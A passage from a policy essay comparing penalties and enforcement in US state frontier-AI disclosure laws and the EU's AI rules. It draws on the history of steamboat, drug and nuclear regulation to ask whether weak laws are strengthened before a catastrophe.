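| State maximum, first violation | $1 million (0.2 percent) | $1 million (0.0033 percent) |
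| New York and Illinois, later violations | $3 million (0.6 percent) | $3 million (0.01 percent) |
| EU, 3 percent of turnover | $15 million | $900 million |

The smaller developer's actual EU ceiling could be slightly higher than $15 million, because the EU's fixed alternative is in euros.

California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is about 17.5 hours of revenue for the smaller developer and 17.5 minutes for the larger one. A fine of 3 percent of annual revenue is about 11 days of revenue for either. California would have to prove 900 separate violations, and impose the maximum fine for each, to match the EU's ceiling for the larger developer.

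The state fine by itself gives a large developer almost no reason to delay a release. Suppose the larger developer expects a new model to bring in an extra $3 billion a year, or about $58 million a week. If it skips a test that its framework requires and releases the model a week early, it takes in about 58 times the maximum state fine for a first violation. The EU's maximum fine equals almost 16 weeks of the extra revenue. Revenue is not profit, and a public finding of dishonesty could lose the company customers, so the state fines may deter more than these figures suggest.

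Even the $10 million maximum penalty that California's legislators abandoned would have been only 0.033 percent of the larger developer's revenue. Lowering the maximum mattered more to developers near the threshold, for which $10 million would have been 2 percent of revenue. A maximum set as a share of revenue, as in the EU, would rise as companies grow.

The EU's advantage is only potential so far, because the Commission may fine companies much less than the maximum. Deterrence depends on both the size of a fine and whether companies expect one. Steamboat crews faced up to ten years' hard labour if their negligence killed someone, but prosecutors brought only 18 cases in ten years and won nine convictions, most of which ended in fines, according to The Waterways Journal's *Subchapter M Is the Latest in a Series of Marine Regulatory Systems* (2018).

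### Disclosure as a substitute or as a first layer

The state laws can be seen as weak precedents because developers don't need permission to release a model, each company writes its own safety standard, and the penalties for breaking that standard are small for a large company. These laws may also make better ones harder to pass, since legislators can say they have already dealt with the problem. Governments that copy SB 53 would get more documents from developers but no new power over a dangerous model.

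Supporters of the laws can answer that disclosure is a first step. Auditors need a written framework to audit, and regulators need incident reports to learn which rules would help. Illinois added an audit requirement a little over nine months after Newsom signed SB 53, and New York added an office that can make rules. The FRONTIER Act would add minimum standards for the frameworks. No catastrophe had happened in the meantime, so legislators can apparently strengthen these laws without one.

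That evidence is real but limited. Illinois restored audits that California had considered and dropped. So far, states have added to the rules on disclosure and checking, but none has added a limit on what a company may release.

The history of steamboats offers some support for the idea that information comes first. After an explosion in 1830, the US Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to find out why boilers burst. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes how the institute's researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved a popular theory that water inside an overheated boiler turned into explosive gas. The paper suggests that government research and the spread of its results may have done more for safety than government rules.

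The information took a long time to reach the people who ran the boats, though. The institute printed only 500 copies of its report, and confusion about the causes continued until 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents printed 10,000 copies of long extracts. Other developers and researchers can easily find SB 53's public frameworks, but its summaries of internal risk go to a single state agency. If one of those summaries described a dangerous behaviour that other laboratories had not noticed, SB 53 would not ensure that they learned of it.

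### Whether weak laws became stronger without a disaster

Congress did strengthen the steamboat law, but only after many more people had died. People were dissatisfied with the 1838 act almost at once, yet Congress took 14 years to replace its inspection system for passenger boats. Between 1841 and 1848, at least 70 explosions killed more than 600 people. In the eight months before the new act passed in August 1852, seven explosions killed over 700 more, according to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*.

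The 1852 act replaced the inspector's opinion with a measurable test. Each year, inspectors had to fill a boiler with water at one and a half times its working pressure. The working pressure could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch. Inspectors also licensed engineers and pilots. The government paid the inspectors, as western boat owners had wanted. In return, Congress also relieved owners of the 1838 act's presumption of negligence when a boiler exploded.

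Langlois and colleagues tried to measure the effects of the two acts using yearly figures for western rivers from 1825 to 1860, controlling for the age of the fleet, crowding and general improvement over time. They found no significant effect from the 1838 act. For the 1852 act, their main estimate was a drop of 1.049 in the natural logarithm of explosions per person-mile, or about 65 percent fewer explosions per person-mile than otherwise expected. The paper is a draft with only eight years of data after the 1852 act, and other improvements at about the same time may explain part of the drop. Even so, the results suggest that specific inspections were much more effective than vague ones.

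The same figures complicate the case for regulation, because explosions per person-mile had already fallen about tenfold between 1825 and 1852 as equipment and skills improved. But people travelled about 40 times as far by steamboat in 1852 as in 1825, so the yearly number of explosions rose from about 4 to 16. Total harm from AI models could grow in the same way as more people use them for more tasks, even if each use becomes much safer.

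The third steamboat law also followed a disaster. The Sultana exploded near Memphis in April 1865 with a badly repaired boiler and far too many passengers, killing an estimated 1,700 or more people. In 1871 Congress put the inspectors under a central authority and let them limit the number of passengers.

American drug law is a closer match for SB 53, because it began with disclosure. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 punished false labels but did not require proof that a medicine was safe or effective. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that the act did not even cover false claims about what a medicine could cure, and Congress banned deliberately fraudulent claims the next year. Congress made that modest improvement without a new disaster, but the larger steps came only after disasters. In 1938, after Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine, had killed more than 100 people, Congress required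 evidence of safety before sale. It required evidence that drugs worked in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster.

These histories don't prove that only a disaster can strengthen a weak law. Steamboats exploded so often that almost any new act of Congress would have followed a recent explosion. Drug disasters were rarer, so the timing of the 1938 and 1962 laws is better evidence for that claim. In both industries, though, the first law had a defect that legislators knew about, and they did not fully fix it until people had died from it.

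Nuclear regulation shows that rules can become stricter without mass casualties. In 1974 Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave the safety work to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). No American reactor disaster had forced it to. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC tightened its requirements for operator training and emergency planning. The accident was a near miss for public health, since people living within fifty miles received an average radiation dose of less than 1 percent of what they get from natural sources in a year. But the NRC could already change its rules and shut reactors down, so it didn't have to persuade a legislature to grant those powers first.

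NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines began with strict precautions, and the agency relaxed them as experiments went well, without waiting for a new statute. Britain could not raise its speed limits for road engines until Parliament passed another act. Whether rules were being tightened or loosened, they seem to have followed new evidence more easily when an agency could revise them.

By that standard, the EU's law has the best chance of becoming stronger before a catastrophe, because the Commission can extend it to more models without a new statute. New York's office has a narrower power over reporting. California's yearly reviews of its definitions (California Legislature) can only produce advice for legislators, who would have to pass a new act to require audits, raise the fines or stop a release. The histories of steamboats and medicines suggest that legislators may not pass such an act before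 a catastrophe.
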